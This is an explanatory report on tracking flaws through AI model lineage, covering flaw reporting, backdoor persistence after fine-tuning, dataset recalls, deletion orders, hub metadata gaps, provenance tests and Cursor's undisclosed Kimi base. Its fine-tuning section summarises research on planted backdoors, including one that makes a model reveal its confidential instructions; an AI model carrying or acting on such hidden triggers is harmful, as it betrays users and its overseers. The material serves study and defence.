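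NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the practice of assigning CVE numbers to frameworks and applications rather than models. It argues that a CVE number should help users find and fix a specific weakness, but hostile prompts can trick any model, so numbering each case would add no information. It compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. It allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because users can distinguish its weights from others.

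This argument is good for weaknesses that all models share, but much less convincing for a flaw that occurs only in one base model and its derivatives, such as the phrase that reveals patients' details. A number would distinguish that family from other models, and evaluators would know what to test for even before anyone had a repair. The AI Vulnerability Database, a separate catalogue, does accept flaws in models, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023.

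Models are also harder to identify than packages. A cryptographic fingerprint identifies an exact copy of an open-weight model, but changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, so it can't connect a fine-tune to its base. Hosted models come in several versions and modes, and customers reach them through different products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need to know the version, mode and product to fix a flaw, but that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

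Tracing flaws isn't a fully solved problem in software either. At a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match a flaw to the products that contain it.

### Telling the people who can act

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for handling flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would fill in a standard report describing the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. For a bad output, they would ideally add how often it appears, since a model may produce it only some of the time. AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A new coordination centre would then send each report to the affected companies along the supply chain. A lineage record would help catalogue those companies,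 which Longpre and Appel acknowledge is difficult because the public often doesn't know which products contain which models.

The 2026 follow-up, FLARE-AI, is an online form with an early public demo. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher can fill in one FLARE-AI form and send it to many developers, databases and security agencies at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face advised on the design. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

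If a researcher reported the phrase that reveals patients' details, FLARE-AI could send the report to the base model's developer. But Longpre and colleagues don't cover flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, leaving them for future work, so the clinic's supplier might never hear about the flaw.

Existing bills of materials have a similar gap. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for signed records of how developers build AI systems, points out that the CycloneDX format can link a known flaw to a component but not to the models that depend on that component. A customer could learn that a training library was flawed but not which models it had affected.

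### Whether a flaw survives fine-tuning

The clinic's fine-tune started with the base model's flaw, but further training may have weakened or removed it. Researchers have studied this by planting backdoors in models and then fine-tuning them on clean data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one the researchers designed to last kept over 99%. They tested it on Qwen and Llama models.

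Good performance on a new task doesn't show that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) trained a model to reveal its confidential instructions under a particular condition, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, yet the model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

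Whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning also depends on where it is in the model. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors in models that control robots. When the researchers confined a backdoor to parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes, it worked 79.8% of the time on real robots after clean fine-tuning, and over 90% of the time in two simulators. Backdoors made with an earlier method worked 31.7–39.4% of the time.

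*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) cites several kinds of backdoor that stay dormant in a base model until somebody fine-tunes it, so an ordinary test of the base model could miss them. If fine-tunes from several companies later failed in the same way, lineage records could help investigators find the common ancestor.

These experiments all involve deliberate attacks, several of them built to survive, so they don't show how often accidental flaws persist. Political censorship is a more natural example. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, refuses to discuss some subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and *R1dacted* (2025) found that this behaviour can pass imperfectly to other models through distillation. The AI search company Perplexity released a derivative of R1 that it described as free of the censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that this model refused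 to discuss ten groups of topics when its weights were compressed to 8 bits, but refused none of them when uncompressed. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed version during development, but one of its engineers confirmed that customers were getting the compressed one.

A supplier who repairs a model can't assume that the repair will still work after someone compresses the model, even though a lineage record would normally treat the uncompressed and compressed versions as nearly identical.

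Fine-tuning can also add flaws that the base model didn't have. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested how well seven public fine-tunes related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, resisted harmful requests. Their scores ranged from 14.2 points below the Instruct model's to 6.2 points above, and averaged 3.1 points below. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation of a base model doesn't carry over to its derivatives, because anyone can remove the safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars.

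Someone has to test a fine-tuned model before marking it "not affected" by a flaw in its base model, the status a software supplier can give a product in a VEX statement. Reading the model's weights or ancestry isn't enough, so until it is tested, a lineage record could support at most "under investigation". Attackers can run tests too, and *One Leak Away* (2025) points out that if a base model's weaknesses survive fine-tuning, anyone who can download the base may be able to threaten a family of products, including some not yet released.

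### Repairing the model

A model's bad behaviour usually doesn't come from a faulty line of code that a programmer can correct. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities, which have a specific and feasible technical fix, from behavioural flaws. Transluce classes most of the problems it finds with models' behaviour and safeguards as behavioural flaws.

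If the developer knows what caused the flaw, the most thorough repair is to remove the cause and retrain the base model. This can be extremely expensive, and it doesn't fix existing derivatives. Everyone who built on the old base would have to repeat their fine-tuning, merging or compression on the new one and test the result. Some will have lost their training data or abandoned the project. People who published only an adapter would probably have to retrain it too, because it was fitted to the old weights.

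A developer that hosts a flawed model can withdraw and replace it for every customer at once, which is easier than persuading thousands of customers to update a program. It can't do this with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A company can also filter a model's inputs and outputs instead of changing the model. The clinic's supplier could probably block the dangerous phrase within a day, and NVIDIA favours dealing with most model weaknesses in the surrounding application. But a filter protects only the products whose operators know they need it and install it. A filter for one phrase may also miss a slightly different phrase with the same effect.

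Unlearning is further training that tries to remove a particular behaviour or piece of knowledge while leaving the rest of the model intact. It should take much less computation than retraining from scratch, but it may only suppress the behaviour. Suppression is one plausible explanation for why refusals returned in Perplexity's model when its weights were rounded, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

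Han and Takahashi's method is the closest of these to a software patch. They used contrasting prompts to find a direction in the base model's activations associated with safe answers, and turned it into a small adapter. They attached the same adapter to many derivatives of that base without training any of them. The patch raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points across the seven Llama fine-tunes and the original Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. Those models had started 4.9 points below the Instruct model, so on average they ended up above it.

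The results were more modest when Han and Takahashi also measured help with cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability. Averaged over all four measures, the patch recovered about 55% of what the Llama models had lost and about 36% for a group of Qwen models, where improving safety increased unnecessary refusals and reduced ability more than it did in the Llama models. They don't claim that the patch would stop an attacker who adapts to it, and they warn that publishing such patches could help people who want to weaken a model's safeguards.

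To use a patch like this, the clinic's supplier would have to know which base its model came from, so a lineage record would also help with repairs. But the patch restores safe behaviour that the base already had. It wouldn't obviously help with the phrase that reveals patients' details, because the base has that flaw too.

### Recalling a dataset

Sometimes the problem is in the training data. The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion links to web images with captions, for AI research. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found over 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports.

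LAION (2024) took the dataset down and urged everyone who used it to delete it or remove the suspect links. It then checked the dataset against fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied mainly by child-protection organisations, so that nobody had to open the links. It removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the links that are no longer included. The new version also leaves out tens of millions of other links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images.

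This works well for copies of the dataset, because each link is a separate entry that someone can find and delete, but a trained model has no such entries. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the cleaned dataset but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

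The connection to LAION is public for at least one popular model. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes an image generator that started from the weights of version 1-2 and was trained further on "laion-aesthetics v2 5+", a selection of LAION's images. Someone who knew about the problem with LAION-5B could therefore find the model by searching model cards for "LAION".

Runway, which had posted Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, removed it in August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report. It described this as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. Other people have since put copies back on Hugging Face, including one described as a mirror of the "now deprecated" original and an "archival re-upload" under another account. Both are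 easy to find because their uploaders say what they are, but a copy with a new name and no description would be much harder to spot.

Nobody could compile a full list of models trained on LAION-5B from public information. LAION points out that the developers of open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma don't disclose how they assembled their training data, and neither do the developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude. Even a record that named LAION-5B would show only that a model might have trained on the flagged images, because they made up about one in 2.6 million links, some of the links were probably dead, and many developers use only part of the dataset. To judge how likely that is, an investigator would need the dataset version, the rule used to select images and the download date.

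### Orders to delete models

The FTC has gone further and ordered companies to delete models because of the data behind them. In 2019, it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete algorithms derived from data the firm had illegally collected from Facebook users. In January 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the unlawfully collected data (quoted in Mintz, 2024).

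Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that an FTC commissioner called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" because the agency had previously let violators keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data. CyberScoop later counted five cases of algorithmic disgorgement since 2019, including one over videos from Amazon's Ring cameras. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* notes that enforcers and litigants in other countries have also started to invoke the remedy and now use it more broadly.

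To fully obey an order like this, a company needs lineage records that show which models it trained on the data, which later models started from those, and where it has deployed them. Everalbum could presumably work this out from its own files. It would be far harder for an open-weight model with thousands of derivatives, most of them belonging to people the order doesn't bind. A court could also reasonably rule either way on whether a student model trained only on the first model's answers was "developed in part using" the original data.

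The phrase "in whole or in part" is also severe because it makes no allowance for how much the data contributed. A few unlawful photos could in principle lead to the deletion of a model trained on millions of lawful ones. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that the remedy has a serious flaw, but notes its supporters' view that it deters violations and helps limit continuing harm. A company that could lose an expensive model this way has a reason not to record where its data came from, unless the law also punishes missing records.

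The FTC may order data deletion less often in future. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". According to Law360's version of the report, Meador didn't rule them out but said that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

### A software package and a model compared

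The table follows a flaw from discovery to repair, first in a software package such as `unzip-lib` and then in a base model.

| Step | Software package | Model | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the product | Name, version and fingerprint, though names are often inconsistent | A fingerprint identifies exact copies of open weights, but not derivatives; hosted models vary by version and mode | Partly |
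| Name the flaw | A CVE number | Usually none for behaviour; deliberately poisoned weights are a possible exception | Mostly not |
| Tell those affected | Public CVE records and supplier notices | Separate reporting systems, with no established way to reach people who built on the model | Mostly not |
| Find products that contain it | Search SBOMs for the package | Search lineage records for the base model, where they exist | Yes, for copied weights |
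| Decide which products are affected | Check whether the product runs the flawed code | Test each derivative, because fine-tuning or compression can weaken a flaw, leave it intact or bring it back | No |
| Make a repair | Correct the code | Retrain, filter, unlearn or attach a patch, often with only partial success | Mostly not |
| Pass the repair on | Adopt the new version and rebuild | Repeat the fine-tuning on a new base, or attach a patch made for that family, then test again | Partly |
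| Withdraw the flawed version | Remove it from the public registry, though copies remain | The same for open weights; the developer can replace a hosted model for everyone | Yes |
| Remove bad source material | Delete the file and rebuild | Delete the entries from the dataset, then retrain every model that learned from them | Only for the dataset |

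## How much ancestry is recorded on model hubs, and how much testing can recover

The clinic's supplier can trace its model to a flawed base only if somebody recorded the connection. On Hugging Face, uploaders can record it in the optional `base_model` field, but *modelDNA* notes that nobody verifies what they enter. They can name one base model, or several for a merge. Hugging Face then infers which of its four relationship labels applies, unless the uploader chooses one. Many software libraries also add information to the model card automatically during upload.

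Some blank fields are oversights. In August 2024, Hugging Face employee davanstrien proposed the missing entry for one model in *Add base_model metadata*, and a maintainer replied "Oh ok thank you!" and accepted it. Hugging Face has also asked volunteers to propose such corrections by hand.

### The declared family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* drew family trees for 1.86 million models by linking each to its declared parents. Many trees are wide and shallow because most of their models derive directly from one popular base, but some reach nearly 40 generations.

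The licence changed on 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links, mostly from companies' own restrictive licences towards standard open-source ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, bans some uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a derivative's licence differs, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those terms. A company that reads only the last model's licence could therefore break rules that still apply to it.

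Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and roughly 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

These trees contain only the relationships that people declared. *TensorDex* (2026) checked all 2,751,212 models on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% had family information. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Some blanks are correct, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare. A completed field can also be wrong, since some people copy the information from another model's page.

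Wrong parent labels seem much rarer than missing ones. *Spanner* compared the weights of 101 models with those of their listed parents and found two that did not match. One of the two has a name that suggests half a billion weights, while its listed parent has about a billion, so the developer may have altered the parent too heavily for the test to recognise it. A handful of other models closely matched their listed parent but matched another model even more closely. The sample wasn't random, and *Spanner* suggests that a larger search would find more cases.

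### What an automatically generated AIBOM contains

In July 2026, Erfan and colleagues measured how much of an AIBOM a program could fill in from a model's Hugging Face page. They kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the 2,942,466 they had records for. They ran OWASP's free generator on each one and used its built-in completeness score. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.70.

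| Category | Points available | Average completeness | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | The AIBOM's format and serial number |
| Basic component details | 20 | 81.75% | The model's name, version and licence |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | Links to the model's page, code and papers |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | The model's supplier and purpose |
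| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | Training datasets, limitations and safety risks |

A generator can fill in required fields such as the format and serial number without any information about the model, so the perfect result for those fields is weak evidence of good documentation. Only 39.35% of the AIBOMs named a training dataset. Nearly all had text in the description field, but only 211 had anything other than placeholder text there. The field-by-field results don't include the base model, so an AIBOM could score well without naming any ancestor.

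Some of the gaps come from the generator. It left "intended use" blank for all 97,940 models, although Hugging Face tells developers to describe it, so the generator probably failed to find the information. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that the same generator found the technical paper for one of the OLMo 2 models but listed the model's energy use as missing, although the technical paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. Xu and colleagues also scored how well the developers of 26 code-writing models had documented ethical sourcing. The average score rose from 1.77 to 2.82 out of 5 when they followed references from the model cards to other documents.

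A regulator who counted blank fields would therefore overestimate how much developers withhold. But a security team searching thousands of AIBOMs for a flawed base model would miss its name if it appeared only in a linked paper.

Model cards often also name the base model in ordinary prose. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program on 2,055 links between derivatives and their known bases, with the structured field removed. The program listed model names in the order they appeared on the card, and the first one was the correct base 54.2% of the time. A more sophisticated method that learned from the network of relationships ranked the correct base first 44.2% of the time. Hugging Face could presumably use a program like the simple one to suggest a base model when an uploader leaves the field blank.

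### Missing steps

Even when a record names the parent, it may omit how the developer made the child. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face. For 52.7% of the models, they found nothing to indicate whether the developer had used fine-tuning, merging, quantization or another method. They trained a classifier to predict the missing labels from each model's tags and configuration file, which holds the settings software needs to load the model.

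They then traced chains of models from earliest ancestor to latest descendant and recorded the sequence of methods in each. The declared labels produced 76 distinct patterns, such as fine-tuning followed by quantization. Adding the predicted labels produced 155 patterns, 86 of which did not appear with the declared labels alone.

The classifier gets about 17% of labels wrong, and a single wrong label could make a common sequence look new, so some of those 86 patterns may not exist. The increase in traceable chains, from 31,795 to 131,788, is probably a more reliable measure of what was missing. Most of the recovered history was ordinary, and fine-tuning alone accounted for 56.62% of chains after the researchers filled the gaps. They also judged that 34.8% of the declared licence patterns contained incompatible terms, such as a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial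 use. The figure was 36.8% with predicted licences included.

Ajibode and colleagues gave each model only one label, which can leave out the teacher it was distilled from. The name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-bnb-4bit refers to the model's teacher (DeepSeek-R1), its base (a Qwen model) and its compression to 4 bits, but under their rules for reading names, the model counts only as quantized.

Developers sometimes leave evidence of the base model by accident. Ajibode and colleagues found text naming a starting model for 93.46% of the models, in either the configuration file or the model card. But in many configuration files, that text was the name of a temporary folder on somebody's computer. After discarding names they couldn't match to a model in their collection, they had 150,951 parent-child pairs.

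### How gaps add up

Suppose four links separate the clinic's model from the original base model: a fine-tune, a merge, another fine-tune and a quantization. If each link independently has a 70% chance of being recorded, the chance that all four are recorded is 0.7⁴, or 24%. For ten links, it is under 3%.

Real gaps probably aren't independent, because careful developers may tend to build on well-documented models. In the extreme case, 70% of chains would be complete and the rest would have no links recorded. The true share of four-link chains that are complete could therefore be well above 24%, though the 70% figure may itself be too high.

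Licence records give some idea of how much is recorded in practice. Xu and colleagues report that Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. If the gaps were independent and equally common at all three points, about 72% of the items at each point would have a declared licence.

A missing link high in the tree obscures the ancestry of the most models. If the first fine-tune doesn't name its base, nobody can use the records to trace its descendants back to that base, even if every later developer filled in the field correctly.

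### Comparing weights

Provenance tests examine the models themselves, so they don't depend on the developer's word. The simplest kind compares two sets of weights. If *a* and *b* are the two models' weights written as long lists of numbers, their cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖)

where the top is the inner product and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists. Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of a million random numbers, centred on zero, typically score within a few thousandths of 0. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that a derivative scores close to 1 against its base, and chance can't plausibly explain a match like that.

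Someone who wants to hide a copy can reorder the units inside the model. This leaves its answers the same but scrambles the list, so a robust test needs a measure that reordering doesn't affect.

High similarity between two models also doesn't show which came first. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, first determined whether two models were directly related and then which was the parent, using regularities they had found in the weights. They rebuilt complex family trees this way.

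*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests a newer method on five trees that the researchers built themselves. The main tree consists of a small Llama model and six descendants. Each of the other four trees changes one thing, such as the size of the base model or the depth of the tree. The largest tree has nine models, and all the fine-tunes used adapters with the same training settings. Success on trees like these would be weak evidence that the method works on a Hugging Face family with 40 generations, merges and missing members.

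False matches become a serious problem when a tool searches a whole hub. If a test wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 1,000, comparing one model with 10,000 possible parents would produce about ten false matches. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as a worse failure than a missed relative. It gives a calibrated probability, shows how the score compares with those of other pairs, and states what the evidence doesn't establish. The researchers tested it on real models whose publishers had confirmed the parentage in their own documentation, rather than rely on the Hugging Face field that the tool is meant to check.

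### Tests that use only a model's outputs

Outsiders can't see a hosted model's weights, so they have to compare its answers with other models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact. The tester sends the suspect model a varied set of random prompts and counts how often its output matches the alleged parent's, and how often it matches the output of control models known not to be the parent. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is no closer to the alleged parent than to the controls. In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the suspect might match the alleged parent 620 times and the closest control 540 times, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

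The result depends heavily on the controls. If the alleged parent is actually a sibling, the suspect will still tend to match it more often than it matches unrelated models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious test. The null hypothesis is that all the remaining candidates are equally close to the suspect, and the test repeatedly shuffles their scores to estimate what chance would produce. If the test can't reject that hypothesis, it doesn't single out any candidate.

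*Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model, but the tester must have the source model's token probabilities. A developer could use it to check whether a competitor's hosted product derives from one of its models. The test assumes that the competitor doesn't recognise the test prompts and alter the answers. A company hiding its base model would have good reason to do this, so failing to find a match is weak evidence that the models are unrelated.

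### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test with a much clearer error rate, for cases where the developer of a base model suspects that someone else's model is derived from it. The test relies on the fact that language models tend to remember text seen late in training better than text seen earlier.

1. Alice shuffled her training examples at random before training, and kept a record of the order.
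2. She uses prompts to estimate how probable Bob's model considers each example.
3. She calculates the correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in her training order. This correlation is the test statistic.

The null hypothesis is that Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run. If so, her random order is unrelated to his probabilities, and the correlation should be close to zero. With *n* examples, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.003 for 100,000 examples. A correlation of 0.018 would be nearly six times that, and chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tries.

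If Bob had trained a separate model on exactly the same text, the test would not flag it unless he had also copied the order in which Alice's model saw that text. Most other comparisons have trouble telling shared training data from shared descent.

The researchers tried the test on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The *p*-value (the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the null hypothesis were true) was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. If Alice used that threshold, she would wrongly accuse an independent developer about once in 100 million tests and miss fewer than 15% of fine-tunes like these.

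The main drawback is that the tester needs the original training data and its order. The developers of Pythia and OLMo have published both, but most developers of popular open-weight models have not, so only those developers could test suspected derivatives of their models. A positive result also doesn't identify the steps between the two models. Bob may have started from somebody else's fine-tune without knowing it was based on Alice's model.

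### Tokenizers and the Pangu dispute

A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, often with more than 100,000 entries. Two developers working separately would almost never produce the same entries in the same order, so an exact match is good evidence of copying. But the developer may have copied only the tokenizer, which is legitimate to reuse in a model trained from scratch. Pythia and OLMo, for example, have largely matching vocabularies but come from separate training runs. A match is most useful as a reason to investigate further. Small technical clues can lead to an answer, as they did when outsiders connected Cursor's coding model Composer 2 to a Chinese base model.

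The evidence is less clear in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had published Pangu's weights, but they couldn't be compared with Qwen's number by number because the models have different layouts. Parts of Pangu are divided into "experts", only some of which run for each token. The group instead measured how spread out the attention weights were in each layer of both models and compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.927.

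Huawei denied training Pangu from another company's model. A reply from the Pangu side applied the same method to other pairs of models and reported correlations above 0.8, including between models from Alibaba and Baichuan, another Chinese company. Critics also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's published code. Huawei said it had used open-source code in line with the licences, and a developer can reuse code without copying any weights.

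The 0.927 score is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models score that high. Each model has only a few dozen layers to compare, and similar designs and training methods could produce similar patterns. Still, the comparison with other pairs doesn't clear Huawei, since Pangu and Qwen had the highest score. Alibaba presumably has Qwen's training order and could try the test that Alice used on Bob, though extensive further training might have weakened the signal.

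### Why distillation is harder to detect

These tests work far less well for distillation. A student built on a different base has none of its teacher's weights, so a weight comparison would normally find no relationship, even if the teacher had generated every training example. If the student and teacher share a base, the comparison would show that they are related, but it would show this even without distillation.

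Output tests have more evidence to use, because students imitate their teachers. In the experiments described earlier, students reproduced their own teachers' sentence patterns, which suggests that a tester can often pick the right teacher from a list. But if the real teacher isn't on the list, the best match will be the wrong model. Text from popular chatbots is also common on the web, so a model can pick up a chatbot's habits even if its developer never queried that chatbot.

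The training-order test could in principle detect a student, since a student isn't independent of its teacher's training run. But the signal would have to survive in text the teacher generated about other things, and the reported results are for fine-tunes. A positive result also wouldn't show whether Bob had copied Alice's weights or only trained on her model's answers.

A tester can therefore sometimes reduce the chance of a false match to one in 100 million for a fine-tune of a well-documented base. When testing a student model, they can realistically expect only a ranking of likely teachers. A developer's own disclosure is thus more valuable for teacher models than for base models, but also harder to check.

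### Signing the record during training

A developer could make much of this testing unnecessary by producing evidence while the model trains. That evidence can be an attestation, a signed statement that particular inputs produced a particular model. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which the training platform, rather than the developer, creates and signs the record.

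1. The developer uploads a starting model, a dataset and the training settings, but can't run any code on the platform.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the software it used.
3. It calculates a cryptographic fingerprint for each input and output.
4. It lists these in an AIBOM and signs it with a private key.
5. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and can compare the fingerprints with the actual files.

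Creating the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a single computer, but the time needed for signing seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

If the platform is honest and its key is secure, the attestation proves that the platform produced this exact model from these files with these settings. Anyone who checked the fingerprints would catch a developer who later swapped the dataset or altered the model. The attestation is therefore much stronger evidence than a model card, which the developer can edit at any time.

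It still requires a good deal of trust. Anyone who stole the private key could sign false records, and a flaw in the platform could let a user interfere with the training. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform would accept a poisoned dataset if it was in the right format. The attestation would correctly identify the file but would not show that it was poisoned.

The same limit applies to ancestry. If a teacher model wrote the dataset, the platform receives only a file of text, and the file's fingerprint doesn't reveal the author. A developer could also fine-tune somebody else's model elsewhere, upload the result as the starting model and train it for a few more minutes. The attestation would be true but would omit the original base. Preventing such omissions would require linked attestations for every earlier step, including any data generation by a teacher. Vandendriessche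 and colleagues leave automatic linking for future work.

Their design also restricts developers. The prototype handles only classification and numerical prediction from images and tables, supports only one software framework, and doesn't let developers supply their own training scripts. A large AI company that trains language models with custom code on its own computers couldn't use it in its current form. Other projects, such as Atlas, rely on processors with a protected area that can attest to what ran inside it. This could allow more flexible training code, but users would have to trust the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from such protected areas.

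## Why developers leave ancestry out

Provenance tests and signed records can expose some false entries, but much of a lineage record would depend on what the developer was willing to disclose. In March 2026, the American company Cursor announced a model without mentioning that it was built from a Chinese one. Separately, US officials accuse Chinese companies of secretly training on American models' outputs, and China's government replies that everyone in the industry does this.

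### Composer 2

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released Composer 2, a model for programming. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, so a specialist could tell that Composer 2 was probably built on one, but the announcement didn't name it.

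VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer who posts as Fynn found the name within hours by looking at the requests that Cursor's software was sending. They contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and RL stands for reinforcement learning. In Fynn's account, the discovery depended on luck. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

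Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger wrote, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and said that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting firm, Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

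Cursor was more open afterwards. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanked the team behind it. Cursor also listed "Built on Kimi K2.5" among the main points when it announced the next version, Composer 2.5. But according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor did not disclose the data it used for further training, which took 85% of the computing power according to Cursor's product page, *Composer*. Customers therefore know the base model but not whether another company's model generated some of the training data. Cursor also says on its product page that it is training a larger model from scratch. That model would have no base to disclose, but it could still be trained on other models' outputs.

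### Whether Cursor broke a rule

Kimi K2.5's licence came closest to requiring developers to name the base model. Under one clause, any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface. A user quoted this clause in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, and asked why the company hadn't followed it.

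Cursor's reported revenue was above $2 billion a year, according to *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026). That is about $167 million a month, over eight times the threshold. Read literally, the licence required Cursor to display the name. But the partnership through Fireworks may have had its own terms that waived the requirement, and Moonshot, which would have had to enforce the clause, publicly congratulated Cursor instead, so it is unclear whether Cursor breached the licence.

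The clause would be even harder to apply to a teacher model. Moonshot first used it in July 2025, for Kimi K2. That month, Duan (2025) asked in *A new kind of badgeware license?* whether the clause would cover someone who only used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained a different model on that data. Duan also asked what counted as a derivative work, which the clause doesn't define.

Public law offered little more. California's AB 2013 requires a summary of training data but doesn't require it to name the base model. The EU's AI Act might have applied. The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original as the provider of a new model. On Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as had gone into the base, or about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offered Composer 2 in the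 EU, it probably had to publish a training summary that named Kimi K2.5.

Cursor could have replied that the Act's duties cover general-purpose models and that Composer 2 only writes code. Sanger had told Bloomberg that the model "won't help you do your taxes". The Act requires the name in the summary, not in a launch announcement, so leaving it out of the announcement doesn't by itself show a breach. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026.

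A clear legal duty to name the base model would probably have led Cursor to name Kimi. The company had permission to use Kimi and confirmed the connection as soon as people asked, and leaving a name out of a blog post is much easier than entering a false one in a legal filing. The public would have learned of the connection only a few hours sooner. A rule would matter more if a company had renamed the model. Had Cursor done so, outsiders would have had to rely on less certain tests of Composer's answers, because Cursor doesn't release the weights they would need to compare with Kimi's.

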